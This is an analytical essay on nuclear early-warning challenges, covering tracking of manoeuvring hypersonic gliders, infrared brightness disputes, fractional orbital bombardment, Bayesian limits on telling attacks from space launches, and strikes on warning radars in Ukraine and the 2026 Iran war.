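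A multiple-model tracker runs several filters side by side, for example one for straight flight, one for a left turn and one for a right turn. After each measurement, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the filters whose predictions were closest. Suppose it begins with 90 per cent of the weight on straight flight and 5 per cent on each turn. Measurements have a typical error of 300 metres, and the glider starts a left turn at 3 m/s². After 20 seconds the glider is 600 metres from the straight path, and a measurement there raises the left-turn weight to about 29 per cent. After 30 seconds the gap is 1,350 metres, and a second measurement raises the weight above 99.9 per cent. (This assumes that the tracker compares both measurements with paths projected from the start of the turn.)

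The tracker can therefore identify a turn within about half a minute, but the measurements don't show when the turn will end. Detecting the turn can make a prediction several minutes ahead worse if the software assumes that the turn will continue. If the glider straightens out after 60 seconds, it will be 49 km to the left of its original line at the five-minute mark. A tracker that assumed the turn would continue would have predicted 135 km, an error of 86 km, while one that ignored the turn would have been wrong by 49 km.

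The choice of models also matters. A blend of "straight" and "left turn" can approximate a gentler left turn. A manoeuvre outside the set, such as a skip off denser air, may fit none of the models, but their weights still add up to 100 per cent, as softmax percentages do. Engineers can detect such a mismatch by monitoring how far the measurements fall from every model's prediction.

#### Learned predictors

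Another approach trains a neural network on many flights, usually simulated, to predict the next part of a path from the part already observed. *Intelligent trajectory recognition and prediction method for hypersonic glider vehicle* uses a library of simulated manoeuvres in four modes: steady glide, skipping, weaving and turning. One network identifies the current mode from the target's motion, and a second network fitted to that mode extrapolates the path. Both are LSTMs, networks that keep a running summary of a sequence. In simulation, the method forecast long manoeuvres quickly and with fairly high accuracy.

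In *Trajectory prediction algorithm based on maneuver analysis for hypersonic glide vehicles*, Liang, Gao and Jing also analyse the vehicle's manoeuvre before predicting its path. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) combines three kinds of neural network in one predictor.

Testing the network on new simulated flights in the same four modes can show whether it has learned those modes, but gives little indication of how it would handle a fifth. Engineers could test this by training on three modes and testing on the fourth, or by holding the sharpest turns out of training and testing on those. Few results from such tests are public, so good average accuracy on simulated flights is weak evidence of how the network would perform in a first wartime encounter.

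The prediction error would depend on how much the manoeuvre differed from those in the training data. If the training data included turns only up to 2 m/s² and a real glider turned at 3 m/s², a predictor that assumed a 2 m/s² turn would be wrong by 45 km after five minutes, a third of the error from predicting a straight path. If it instead classified the turn as the start of a weave, it would predict a swing back that did not happen, and the error could be larger than from predicting a straight path.

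Some newer predictors build the equations of flight into the network. Gravity, lift and drag work the same way in an unfamiliar manoeuvre, so the network has to estimate only what the guidance system controls, mainly the glider's bank and its angle to the airflow. Other predictors give the network information about the attacker's possible intentions, such as the direction of a supposed target or of zones the glider might avoid. This helps if the scenario's designers guessed the attacker's plans correctly. The first approach seems more promising for new manoeuvres, though it still requires good values for the vehicle's lift and drag, which may be unknown for a new design.

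The attacker's guidance may also change. Osborn describes Chinese research from 2022 that proposes using AI to change a glider's path during flight in response to interceptors, whereas most manoeuvres today are programmed before launch. He doubts the idea has reached operational weapons. If it did, the distribution of glider paths would depend partly on the defender's actions, so a fixed library of manoeuvres would be a poor sample of those paths.

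### How bright is a glider?

Satellites can track a glider after its booster burns out only if they can detect it, which depends on how much infrared light its hot skin emits. A public dispute over this question produced unusually specific numbers, given in kilowatts per steradian (kW/sr), the power an object radiates toward an observer per unit of solid angle.

Tracy and Wright compared the glider's infrared emission with the detection thresholds of two generations of American satellites. The real thresholds are secret, so they used estimates. For the older Defense Support Program satellites, they used a narrow infrared band and a threshold of 20 kW/sr, which other researchers had inferred from the satellites' record of detecting Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. For the newer SBIRS, they used a wider band and a threshold of 6 kW/sr, from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical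 system like SBIRS.

To calculate brightness, they used a published formula for the heat that flows into the skin. They then found the temperature at which the skin radiates heat away as fast as it arrives, and from that temperature the infrared emission in each band. Two aerospace engineers, Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, repeated the exercise with a detailed simulation of the airflow. The results for a glider at 6 km/s are:

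| Calculation | Narrow band (assumed threshold 20 kW/sr) | Wide band (assumed threshold 6 kW/sr) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright | 43 | about 370 |
| Candler and Leyva, same altitude (49.7 km) | 4.9 | 29 |
| Candler and Leyva, corrected altitude (57.1 km) | 2.95 | 22.1 |

Whether the older satellites could detect the glider depends on the calculation. Its brightness is twice their threshold in the first calculation and well below it in the other two. SBIRS could detect the glider in all three, since even the lowest figure is more than three times its threshold.

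Part of the gap comes from the angle at which the glider meets the air. Candler and Leyva found that it flies most efficiently with its nose up by about 14 degrees, so that the upper surface, which faces the satellites, leans away from the airflow and stays cooler. They inferred an angle of 5.5 degrees from the temperatures that Tracy and Wright published, which would give the glider far too little lift to stay level. They also found that the heating formula overestimated temperatures in these conditions, and that its turbulent-flow version rested on only two cases from the Space Shuttle. The altitude needed correcting because the drag estimate did not match the assumed vehicle. With the corrected value, the glider flies higher, in thinner air, and heats up less.

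In their reply, Tracy and Wright (2023) accepted the new aerodynamic data as a significant improvement. They said they had in effect assumed an angle of zero, and had judged the emission so far above the SBIRS threshold that other angles wouldn't change the conclusion. For zero angle and smooth airflow, their simpler method gave 91 kW/sr in the wide band, and Candler and Leyva's simulation gave about 120 kW/sr. The two methods are therefore reasonably close when the inputs match.

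The reply also cited a third calculation, from *Infrared radiation characteristics of a hypersonic vehicle under time-varying angles of attack* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), which simulated the airflow around the same type of vehicle. At 5.4 km/s and a similar nose-up angle, the result was about 100 kW/sr, compared with about 18 kW/sr from Candler and Leyva. Different altitudes explain part of that gap, but Tracy and Wright could not account for the rest. The two detailed simulations differ by a factor of more than five, and there are no public measurements from a real flight to show which is more accurate.

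Tracy and Wright had argued that organisations developing hypersonic weapons spread exaggerated claims about how hard the weapons are to detect. Candler and Leyva took their own lower figures as refuting this argument. Tracy and Wright replied that SBIRS detects the glider in both analyses, which contradicts the claim that gliders are nearly invisible. They are right on that narrow point, although the lower figures leave a much smaller margin for detection at slower speeds.

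Even if analysts agree that satellites can detect gliders, a classifier trained on the wrong brightness may misclassify them. Suppose engineers used Tracy and Wright's method to simulate gliders for training. At 6 km/s, the simulated gliders would have a wide-band brightness near 370 kW/sr. If Candler and Leyva are right, a real glider would be about one-seventeenth as bright, and the classifier might reject the satellite's detection as a false track. In the reverse case, a classifier trained on dim gliders would receive data on one far brighter than its training examples, perhaps bright enough to resemble the plume of a small missile.

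Some features depend less on which brightness estimate is right. The ratio of wide-band to narrow-band brightness is 8.6 for Tracy and Wright, and 5.9 and 7.5 for Candler and Leyva's two cases. The ratio varies much less than the brightness because it changes more slowly with temperature. A sensor that measured both bands could use it, although the narrow-band signal might be too weak. Engineers could also train on the full range of brightness, from 22 to 370 kW/sr, but this would increase the overlap with harmless sources.

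Brightness also changes during flight. Niu and colleagues found that changes in the glider's angle to the air strongly affect its emission, and the effect depends on the viewing direction and on how fast the angle changes. A manoeuvre can therefore change the glider's path and brightness together. A training set with carefully simulated paths but a fixed brightness for each glider would omit that connection.

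### Satellites that follow the glide

Lower orbits help with faint targets because the light a sensor receives falls with the square of the distance. Moving the same sensor from 36,000 km away to 2,000 km would increase the signal about 320 times, far more than the factor of 17 in the brightness dispute, although satellites in low orbit often carry smaller telescopes, which reduces the gain. *Analysis of signal-to-noise ratio for space-based infrared detection of intercontinental glide vehicles* calculates that a low-orbit American system, the Space Tracking and Surveillance System, would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 to 100,000. It needs a ratio of about 3 for tracking and 30 for recognition. Even if the assumed glider were 17 times too bright, the lowest ratio would still be about 60.

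The American Missile Defense Agency launched two prototypes of a more specialised sensor, the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS), in February 2024. In March 2025 they collected data on a manoeuvring hypersonic test target while a Navy destroyer tracked it and simulated an interception. This test is better evidence than any brightness calculation, but the flight was planned for a known time and place. Japan has budgeted $24.6 million for its own orbital test of infrared glider tracking, partly aboard its HTV-X1 cargo spacecraft, according to Universe Magazine's *How the HTV-X1-based infrared space tracker for hypersonic objects works*.

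By late 2026 the gap has narrowed but not closed. In August Osborn still counted HBTSS among emerging technologies. A low-orbit satellite has a given area in view for only about ten minutes, so a 25-minute glide would probably involve at least two handovers. At each handover, the system could lose the track or attach it to the wrong object. A good position estimate also usually requires two satellites to view the target at once.

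In the supplement to their 2023 article, Wright and Tracy doubt that the new satellites are essential. They argue that ground and ship radars can detect shorter-range gliders early enough for interceptors to engage them, so better interceptors would help more than better sensors. This argument is reasonable for defending a ship or a base. It is weaker for nuclear warning, which aims to identify an attack many minutes before the weapons arrive, because detecting a glider only in its last 400 km of flight is too late for that.

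New low-orbit satellites also change the data. They move quickly over the ground, view targets from different angles and against different backgrounds, and may record different bands. The false-track software for SBIRS was trained on SBIRS archives, so applying it unchanged to low-orbit data would introduce a covariate shift even for ordinary missiles. The new satellites will need their own archive, which in peacetime will gain recordings of ballistic missiles and space launches much faster than recordings of gliders.

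Future sensors may also be able to detect gliders by their wakes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*, the analyst Dahlgren mentions research on the wakes of hypersonic weapons, where material torn from the vehicle may react and emit unusual wavelengths. These emissions might distinguish gliders from clutter more reliably than brightness alone, but a classifier would again need examples of them.

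### An evolutionary weapon and unfamiliar data

Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Over intercontinental distances, the glider they studied arrived somewhat sooner than a ballistic missile launched on the same booster along an ordinary high arc, but later than one on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and shorter. Manoeuvring is not new either. Decades ago, the United States tested ballistic warheads that steer during re-entry.

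Defense News' *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) objected that Wright and Tracy had studied only long-range gliders, a subset of the Pentagon's hypersonic programmes. The objection matters for American procurement, since most current projects have shorter ranges, but less for warning of an intercontinental nuclear attack, which involves long ranges. Wright and Tracy later analysed shorter-range gliders too, and found that ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads could often do the same job as well or better.

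The controversy continues in Atlantic Council's *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses* (2026), whose position is clear from its title. Its industry task force included executives from Lockheed Martin and GE Aerospace. Tracy and Wright would expect such organisations to favour the technology. Commercial interest is a good reason to check their technical claims, but it doesn't make them false.

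The case for calling hypersonic glide vehicles "evolutionary" is strong on speed and military effect. But a learned warning system depends on how closely new data resemble its training data, and by that standard the change is large. On its planned test route, the HTV-2 was to glide below 50 km for about 60 per cent of the distance. A manoeuvring warhead on a long-range ballistic missile would spend well under 10 per cent of its path that low, so a model trained on such missiles would have few examples of the conditions in which a glider spends most of its flight.

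Tracy and Wright also argue that gliders are unlikely to greatly reduce the time available to respond, because satellites detect the launch and can follow most of the glide. That holds if leaders will act on infrared data alone. If they insist on radar confirmation near the target, the time left may fall from about nine minutes to two or three.

In the simulations, the glider and the ballistic missile on the depressed trajectory had identical boosters and similar boost paths, so infrared data from the launch may not show which of them is in flight. The difference becomes obvious only when the glider levels off, about ten minutes after launch. Until then, any single predicted impact point that a system displays depends on which weapon is assumed, and the two possible points may be thousands of kilometres apart.

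## Fractional orbital bombardment and attacks that resemble space launches

The launch of a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) can look like a satellite launch, because the weapon moves like a satellite for most of its flight. A hypersonic glider, by contrast, takes off like a missile. A rocket places the FOBS weapon in low orbit, and a smaller rocket later slows it so that it falls on its target before completing one revolution of the Earth.

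### Less than one revolution

An ICBM's booster stops firing at about 7 km/s, slightly too slow for orbit, so the warhead's path curves back to the ground. At 7.8 km/s and an altitude of 240 km, an object stays in orbit because the Earth's surface curves away as fast as the object falls. It has to slow down to return to the ground, as FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons In Space* (2025) explains, so a FOBS carries a braking rocket. In the Soviet design, this rocket fired for one minute, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005).

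| Object | Path after the booster stops | How it comes down |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM warhead | A high arc that already leads back to the ground | Gravity alone |
| FOBS | A low orbit, in the Soviet case no higher than about 240 km | A braking rocket, within the first revolution |
| Satellite | An orbit, which may start out equally low | Air drag or a braking burn, usually months or years later |
| Weapon stationed in orbit | An orbit that it keeps until someone orders an attack | A braking rocket, after any number of revolutions |

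The distinction between a FOBS and a weapon stationed in orbit is mostly legal. The Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967, forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit. A few weeks later, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the Soviet system did not violate the treaty because the weapon would complete only a fraction of an orbit. *Two Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Kawame, 2024) describes an official, Edward Welsh, objecting that an object is in orbit whether or not it completes a circuit. Welsh was right about the physics, because a weapon and a satellite in the same orbit move identically until the weapon's braking rocket fires.

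The calculation that software uses to predict where an ICBM will land gives no impact point for an object in orbit, whether the object is a weapon or a weather satellite. During the moonrise alarm of 1960, NORAD staff took the lack of impact predictions as a sign that there was no attack. They were right, but the same reasoning would fail for a FOBS.

### The Soviet system

The American warning radars of the 1960s faced north, and Soviet designers wanted a weapon that could go around them. Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, a secret note from the State Department's head of intelligence, counted eleven probable tests by August of that year. He warned that the weapon could reach some American targets from the south without any warning from those radars. Even on the Arctic route, a radar would detect it only about 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 km)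 away, roughly four minutes before it arrived. The horizon formula for gliders gives similar figures, with an object at an altitude of 240 km coming into view 1,720 km away and covering that distance in 3.8 minutes.

The southern route from Soviet launch sites to the central United States is about 30,000 km and takes a little over an hour in low orbit. The northern route takes about 25 minutes, compared with half an hour for an ICBM.

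The Soviet Union deployed its first orbital missiles in November 1968 and put the first regiment on alert in August 1969, according to FAS. (FPRI dates the deployment to 1967, but the weapon was still in testing then.) The force eventually had 18 silos. According to Kawame, the missiles carried no nuclear warheads until 1972, and by then the southern route had lost much of its value. Over-the-horizon radars and new infrared satellites could detect the launch itself, whichever way the missile flew afterwards, and submarines could also attack from unexpected directions. Soviet negotiators agreed to give up the system in the SALT II arms treaty of 1979, and the last missile went off duty in February 1983.

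In 1968, after more than two years of test flights, the CIA still could not tell whether the Soviet Union was developing an orbital weapon, an ICBM for depressed trajectories or a missile that could do both. Analysts had recordings and plenty of time, but the flights they had observed were consistent with all three.

### A Chinese test and a forecast for 2035

In the summer of 2021, China flew a hypersonic glide vehicle around the world on a rocket and released it toward a target. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, cite Pentagon figures that it flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes. That distance is roughly the Earth's circumference, so the flight was nearly a full orbit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) identifies the rocket as a Long March, a type that China uses to launch satellites.

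Much about the test remains in dispute. China called it a routine test of a reusable space vehicle. Kawame, following the Financial Times, gives two test dates, 27 July and 13 August, and says the glider missed its target by about 40 km. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg quoted General John Hyten, then the second-ranking American officer, as saying that it hit a target in China. American officials also reportedly saw the glider release a projectile as it approached the target. Kawame considers the release, if it happened, more significant than the orbital flight.

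Bowen and Hunter, in *Chinese Fractional Orbital Bombardment*, think it unlikely that the test involved ground-breaking technology, and warn against treating a flight test as a deployment. The Chinese and American explanations may both be partly true. A reusable spaceplane and an orbital glider must both leave orbit, survive re-entry and steer to a chosen place, so one flight could serve both programmes. After five years, outside analysts have not settled which purpose China had in mind.

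DIA (2025), a one-page chart from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, lists no FOBS in service today and projects 60 for China and fewer than 12 for Russia by 2035. The agency published the chart to support Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. PISM, a Polish research institute, notes that it came out in place of a formal estimate by all the intelligence agencies. The Washington Times (2026) later attributed a figure of 70 Chinese weapons to the DIA, but this may be a mistake, because the newspaper's other projections match the 2025 chart. No newer official figure for FOBS has surfaced, although FPRI (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin has revived the Soviet idea.

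### An unfamiliar direction

A warhead approaching from the south is an example of covariate shift, because its direction is unusual but its correct label is unchanged. Part of the difficulty is missing data, because a radar that faces north records nothing to the south. A classifier trained on Arctic tracks may also give a low score to a real attack that crosses the South Pacific.

Wider sensor coverage can reduce both problems. Asia Times' *China's Space Plane Puts Mysterious Wingmen in Orbit* cites Bowen and Hunter's view that American satellites can detect launches and spacecraft burns from almost any point on or above the Earth. FPRI's 2025 study recommends continued investment in sensors that can detect missiles fired toward the South Pole. According to Dnes.bg, the deputy head of US Space Command wants satellites to track a weapon through its whole flight. That is difficult once the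 payload is coasting in orbit, because it is far dimmer than its booster was. Much of the tracking would therefore be done by the radars and telescopes that track satellites.

Sensors along the route can also collect training data, since rockets carrying imaging satellites often fly south to reach polar orbits. However, recordings of these flights are all labeled "space launch", so the more of them a classifier learns from, the more confidently it will classify a southbound weapon as a space launch.

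### A likelihood ratio of 1

Suppose an attacker launches a weapon on a satellite rocket, from a spaceport, into an orbit that satellites use. A plume, climb and speed at burnout that never came from an attack in earlier recordings would now come from one, a change called concept shift. Adding an "orbital weapon" category would not help if the weapon's sensor readings were the same as those of a satellite launch.

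Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the chance that a given launch is an attack is 1 in 10,000 beforehand, or odds of 1 to 9,999. If the observations are equally probable under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1:

odds after the evidence = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 1 = 1 ÷ 9,999

The chance is still 1 in 10,000, whichever model processes the data. A model's score depends on its input, so if attacks and satellite launches produce the same inputs equally often, they also produce each score equally often. Any threshold that detects a given share of attacks will therefore trigger an alarm for the same share of satellite launches.

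*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, a statement to Congress by DIA director Adams, reports 93 Chinese and 17 Russian space launches in 2025. At 110 launches a year, a warning system that could not distinguish attacks from space launches would raise about 99 false alarms a year if it caught 90 per cent of attacks. If its operators would accept only one false alarm in ten years, it would catch about one attack in 1,100.

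The observations would probably never be exactly as probable under an attack as under a space launch. A better model might be worth having because it could find a small difference in the plume that a weaker model missed. But if that difference made the data three times as probable under an attack, the chance of an attack would rise only to 3 in 10,000. Reaching an even chance would take a likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

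The argument is also weaker for a large attack. China launches a space rocket about once every four days. If launches were randomly timed, the chance that another would follow within ten minutes would be about 1 in 570, and ten launches within ten minutes would almost never happen. One or two weapons could still do great harm. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American planners expected the Soviet Union to use FOBS against command centres around Washington before its main force attacked.

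If an analyst raised the prior probability of an attack to 1 in 100 during a crisis, data with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave it at 1 in 100. No archive contains an orbital attack, so a classifier could learn a prior of effectively zero from its training data, and even a high likelihood ratio would then leave its estimate near zero.

### Evidence that could break the tie

Only information from outside the ambiguous launch data can distinguish between the two explanations. The times below are rough estimates for a flight on the southern route.

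| Evidence | When it arrives | What would suggest an attack | Weakness in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload intelligence | Days to months before launch | Signs of a warhead at the launch site | Countries also keep ordinary military satellites secret |
| Launch notice | Usually before launch | No notice | The attacker can issue a false one, and a real one may not reach the crew |
| Launch site | Within about a minute of launch | A missile base | A spaceport proves little if the weapon uses a satellite rocket |
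| Orbit | About 10 minutes after launch | A very low orbit that soon crosses the United States | Some satellites start in similar orbits |
| Braking burn | Perhaps 5 to 15 minutes before impact | A descent toward American territory | Little time remains |

A missing launch notice changes the estimated chance of an attack more than a notice does. Suppose countries announce 95 per cent of satellite launches and half of attackers would issue a false notice. A notice then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and roughly halves the chance of an attack. A missing notice has a ratio of 10 and raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. But a country that had just lost satellites in a war might launch replacements in a hurry, without announcing them. If it announced only 60 per cent of its launches, the ratio for a missing notice would fall from 10 to 1.25.

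Launch notices do not reach everyone even in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues report that before China test-fired an ICBM into the Pacific in 2024, it notified the United States, France and other countries, but not Japan or the Philippines. In 1995, Norway's notice of its research rocket launch did not reach the Russian radar crews.

The launch site can be ambiguous too. The Soviet Union built its FOBS silos near Tyuratam, the range where it had launched Sputnik. A launch from a field of ICBM silos would be much stronger evidence of an attack, but an attacker using a satellite rocket would not need to launch from one.

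Hughes listed signs that a country was preparing for war, including the posture of its forces, civil defence and the activities of its leaders. He judged that FOBS would not affect these signs. They are useful for setting the prior probability of an attack, but during a crisis they would raise suspicion of every launch, including those of the replacement satellites. They give little indication of what a particular rocket is carrying. Intelligence about the payload could reveal more, if an agency had it and could pass it to the warning crew in time.

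The payload's behaviour in orbit is harder to fake. A second burn that lifts it to a higher orbit makes an immediate attack much less likely. A braking burn makes an attack more likely, although spacecraft returning to Earth also brake, usually to land at home or in empty ocean. A descent toward Washington could have a likelihood ratio in the thousands in favour of an attack. So on the southern route, infrared satellites could give more than an hour's notice that a rocket had taken off, but perhaps only ten minutes' notice that it was an attack. A model that reasons well could combine all this evidence correctly, but it would still have to wait for the braking burn.

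### A nuclear-powered missile and an unknown warhead

In October 2025, Russia tested Skyfall, a nuclear-powered cruise missile known in Russia as Burevestnik. Adams confirms that a test took place. Russia's chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, said the missile flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours, an average of roughly 930 km/h, or about the speed of an airliner. After the initial boost, the missile has no rocket plume for warning satellites to follow. A radar at sea level could detect a missile flying at 100 metres only within about 36 km. Like a hypersonic glide, such a flight would be a new class for a classifier built around ballistic missiles.

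In a short track, Skyfall might be indistinguishable from an ordinary cruise missile, since both can fly low and below the speed of sound. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1. An ordinary cruise missile runs out of fuel after a few thousand kilometres at most, so a continuous track of 10,000 km would rule it out. With better sensor coverage, operators could therefore identify the missile, but they might not know whether the flight was a test or an attack until the missile turned away or neared a target. At subsonic speed, they could have hours to ask Moscow.

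Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead come closer to a lasting ratio of 1. China's DF-26, with a range of about 4,000 km, is one example. Kristensen and colleagues cite a Pentagon estimate of 550 missiles, and they assign perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to the force. A missile picked at random would therefore have about an 18 per cent chance of carrying a nuclear warhead. If its plume and path were the same with either warhead, tracking it would not change that probability.

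China would not choose a missile at random. Its policy of not using nuclear weapons first suggests a lower probability that a DF-26 launched early in a conventional war carries a nuclear warhead, while an attack on China's nuclear forces might justify a higher estimate. Flight recordings can't help analysts choose between these estimates, because no DF-26 has ever been used in a nuclear attack.

China probably stores nearly all its nuclear warheads away from the launchers, so an intelligence agency might detect crews moving them before a launch. The agency might also know which brigade fired, but one DF-26 brigade reportedly trains for both nuclear and conventional missions. Some analysts believe that crews can swap the warhead even after loading the missile onto its launcher. Without earlier evidence, the explosion might be the first conclusive sign of which warhead the missile carried.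 Kristensen and colleagues warn that the United States could mistake a conventional DF-26 strike on one of its bases for a nuclear one and retaliate with nuclear weapons. If a warning display showed the probability that a DF-26 was nuclear, that number would come from assumptions about China's arsenal and intentions, because the sensors would have measured nothing about the warhead.

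## Jammed, damaged and destroyed sensors

The glider and orbital examples assumed that the sensors were working. In a war, an opponent may jam or bomb them, and even a familiar missile can then produce unfamiliar data. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian warning radar in 2024, and Iran struck American-made radars around the Persian Gulf in 2026.

### Four states of a sensor

A cut cable and a direct hit on a sensor can have the same effect on a model's input, because both stop the data. It is therefore more useful to sort failures by what data reach the model than by what happened to the hardware.

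| State | What reaches the model | Possible cause | How software might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | Nothing, or a gap | A destroyed radar or a broken link | The stream stops |
| Noisy data | Readings scattered widely around the truth, often with extra false detections | Jamming, clutter or a damaged antenna | The scatter grows |
| Biased data | Readings that are all wrong in the same direction | A misaligned antenna or a faulty clock | Another sensor disagrees |
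| False data that look sound | Normal readings of something that isn't there, or of an empty sky that isn't empty | An exercise recording on a live system, or a frozen feed | Possibly nothing in the data |

Suppose a radar's measurements have a typical error of 300 metres. If jamming triples the error, the readings will fall much farther from the tracker's predictions, so the software can soon detect the problem and give that radar less weight. People find noisy data hard to interpret too. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, describes Kuwaiti operators with a cluttered radar picture who took three American F-15E fighters for Iranian threats and shot them down. (Epic Fury is the American name for the 2026 campaign against Iran.)

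A steady bias of 300 metres is harder to find. If the tracker has used the biased radar from the start, the whole track is 300 metres off and each new reading fits it well. A second sensor's readings would disagree with the radar's, but it might take a third sensor to show which of the two was wrong.

False data are hardest to notice when they have the timing, format and scatter of real data. If their likelihood ratio is 1, as it can be for a weapon launched on a satellite rocket, no test on the readings alone will expose them. The training tape that caused the 1979 alarm at NORAD had this property because it was made to imitate an attack. More recently, on 12 July 2026, a technical fault sent people in central Israel a false advance warning of missile fire from Iran (בן קימון ופוקס, 2026, *קיבלתם הבוקר התרעה על ירי מאיראן?*, Ynet). The warning came in an ordinary form after months of real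 attacks, so the recipients had little reason to doubt it.

### Two sensors, then one

If infrared satellites and radar each falsely indicate an attack in 1 hour out of 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour only once in 1,000,000 hours. Each would give a false alarm in about nine hours a year, but both would do so in the same hour only about once in 114 years.

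Now suppose the radar is lost. If commanders accept a satellite indication by itself, their false-alarm rate rises a thousandfold. If they still require confirmation from that radar, they cannot confirm an attack. They could ask for stronger infrared evidence, but they would then miss more faint missiles. They could also wait for another radar farther along the route, which would take time. Overlapping coverage limits the problem, because losing one radar removes confirmation only along routes that no other radar can observe.

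Bayes' rule gives the same result for the probability of an attack. If each sensor also registers 99 out of 100 real attacks, one indication has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, and two together have a ratio of about 980,000. If the prior odds that an attack is under way in a given hour are one to a million, one indication raises the probability to about 1 in 1,000, and two raise it to roughly 1 in 2.

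### When the errors are not independent

If both sensors have the same error rate, p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 1 in 1,000, even a very small correlation outweighs the first term.

| Correlation between errors | Hours per million in which both err | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 114 years |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 years |
| 0.1 | 101 | 14 months |
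| 1 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |

If the correlation were 0.01, ten years of operation would produce about one joint false alarm on average, with a 38 per cent chance of none. A decade without one is therefore weak evidence that the errors are independent.

Sensor errors can also be correlated when neither sensor affects the other. Suppose that jamming or some other wartime condition disturbs 1 hour in 1,000, and that each sensor is independently wrong in half of those hours and in 1 in 2,000 of the rest. Each sensor's average error rate is still about 1 in 1,000, but both are wrong together in about 1 hour in 4,000, which is 250 times the rate if their errors were independent. Within a disturbed hour, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 4. Engineers who measured independence on an ordinary day would be right about ordinary days, but would greatly underestimate how often both sensors fail together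 in the disturbed hours, when accurate warning matters most.

Satellites and radars rely on different physics, but they may share communications, clocks and software. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reports that General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, described persistent jamming of satellite links and GPS in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. GPS also supplies accurate time to much military equipment, so losing it could cause the same error in several sensors at once. It is not publicly known whether the jamming affected any warning data.

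### Armavir and Orsk

Ukraine attacked two sites in Russia's nuclear warning network in May 2024. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, dates the first attack, at Armavir, east of Crimea, to 22 May. Satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars there. TWZ's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) dates the attack to 22 or 23 May and describes ground-level pictures in which both radar buildings appear severely damaged.

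The second attack was on a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, calls the attack apparently unsuccessful. Only one site is therefore confirmed to have been badly damaged.

Acton thinks redundancy in the Russian network kept the loss of performance small, but TWZ notes that losing overlapping coverage could make false positives harder to eliminate. Crews with a radar missing may have fewer ways to check a puzzling track like the one Russian crews had to judge in 1995. Acton argues that even Russia's opponents should want its warning system to be reliable, because a government that fears a disarming attack may act on a false or misread warning.

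### The Iranian strikes

American and Israeli forces began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against bases across the region. The most important radar it targeted was an AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a fixed early-warning radar related to those at Fylingdales and in Greenland. It has three flat antennas, or faces, which together cover the whole horizon. Iran also attacked sites with the AN/TPY-2, a smaller transportable radar used with the THAAD missile-defence system.

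| Site | What the public evidence shows | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar, AN/FPS-132 | Damage to at least one of the three faces | Whether the radar still works in part |
| Muwaffaq Salti, Jordan, AN/TPY-2 | A hit that apparently destroyed the radar | The official account of the loss |
| Prince Sultan, Saudi Arabia, portable radar | A hit and a charred shelter | The extent of the damage |
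| Al Ruwais and Al Sader, United Arab Emirates, AN/TPY-2 sites | Damage to buildings | Whether the radars suffered damage |
| Naval base in Bahrain | A hit on a large dome | Whether the dome held a radar or a satellite terminal |

Most of the early details come from TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*, which collected satellite images and press reports in the first week of the war. It dates the strike on the Qatar radar to the first day. The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (2026) supports that date. On 28 February it reported Iran's claim and a Qatari defence official's confirmation that Iran had targeted a radar in the north of the country. An April article in The Aviationist (2026) about new photographs from the ground dates the strike to March and places the radar at Al Udeid Air Base. The date of 28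 February is better supported because reports of the strike appeared that day.

The Bahrain case shows that images can be misread. Radars and satellite terminals both sit inside round domes, and observers first thought the dome in Bahrain housed a radar. TWZ cites a later assessment that it housed communications equipment. But eight months into the war, the Associated Press analysis *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (Reo, Magdy and Toropin, 2026) still described Iran as destroying enclosures that protected radar systems in Bahrain and Kuwait.

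US officials have been slow to confirm damage and have described it only in general terms. Twelve days into the war, US Central Command had confirmed the loss of only four aircraft (CSIS, *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*). In August, General Whiting said that key radars had been hit (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*). The Pentagon's inspector general published the first official oversight report in September. In it, Central Command acknowledges damage to hundreds of buildings at bases in eight countries, but the report gives no details of the military facilities (Military Times, 2026, *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft*).

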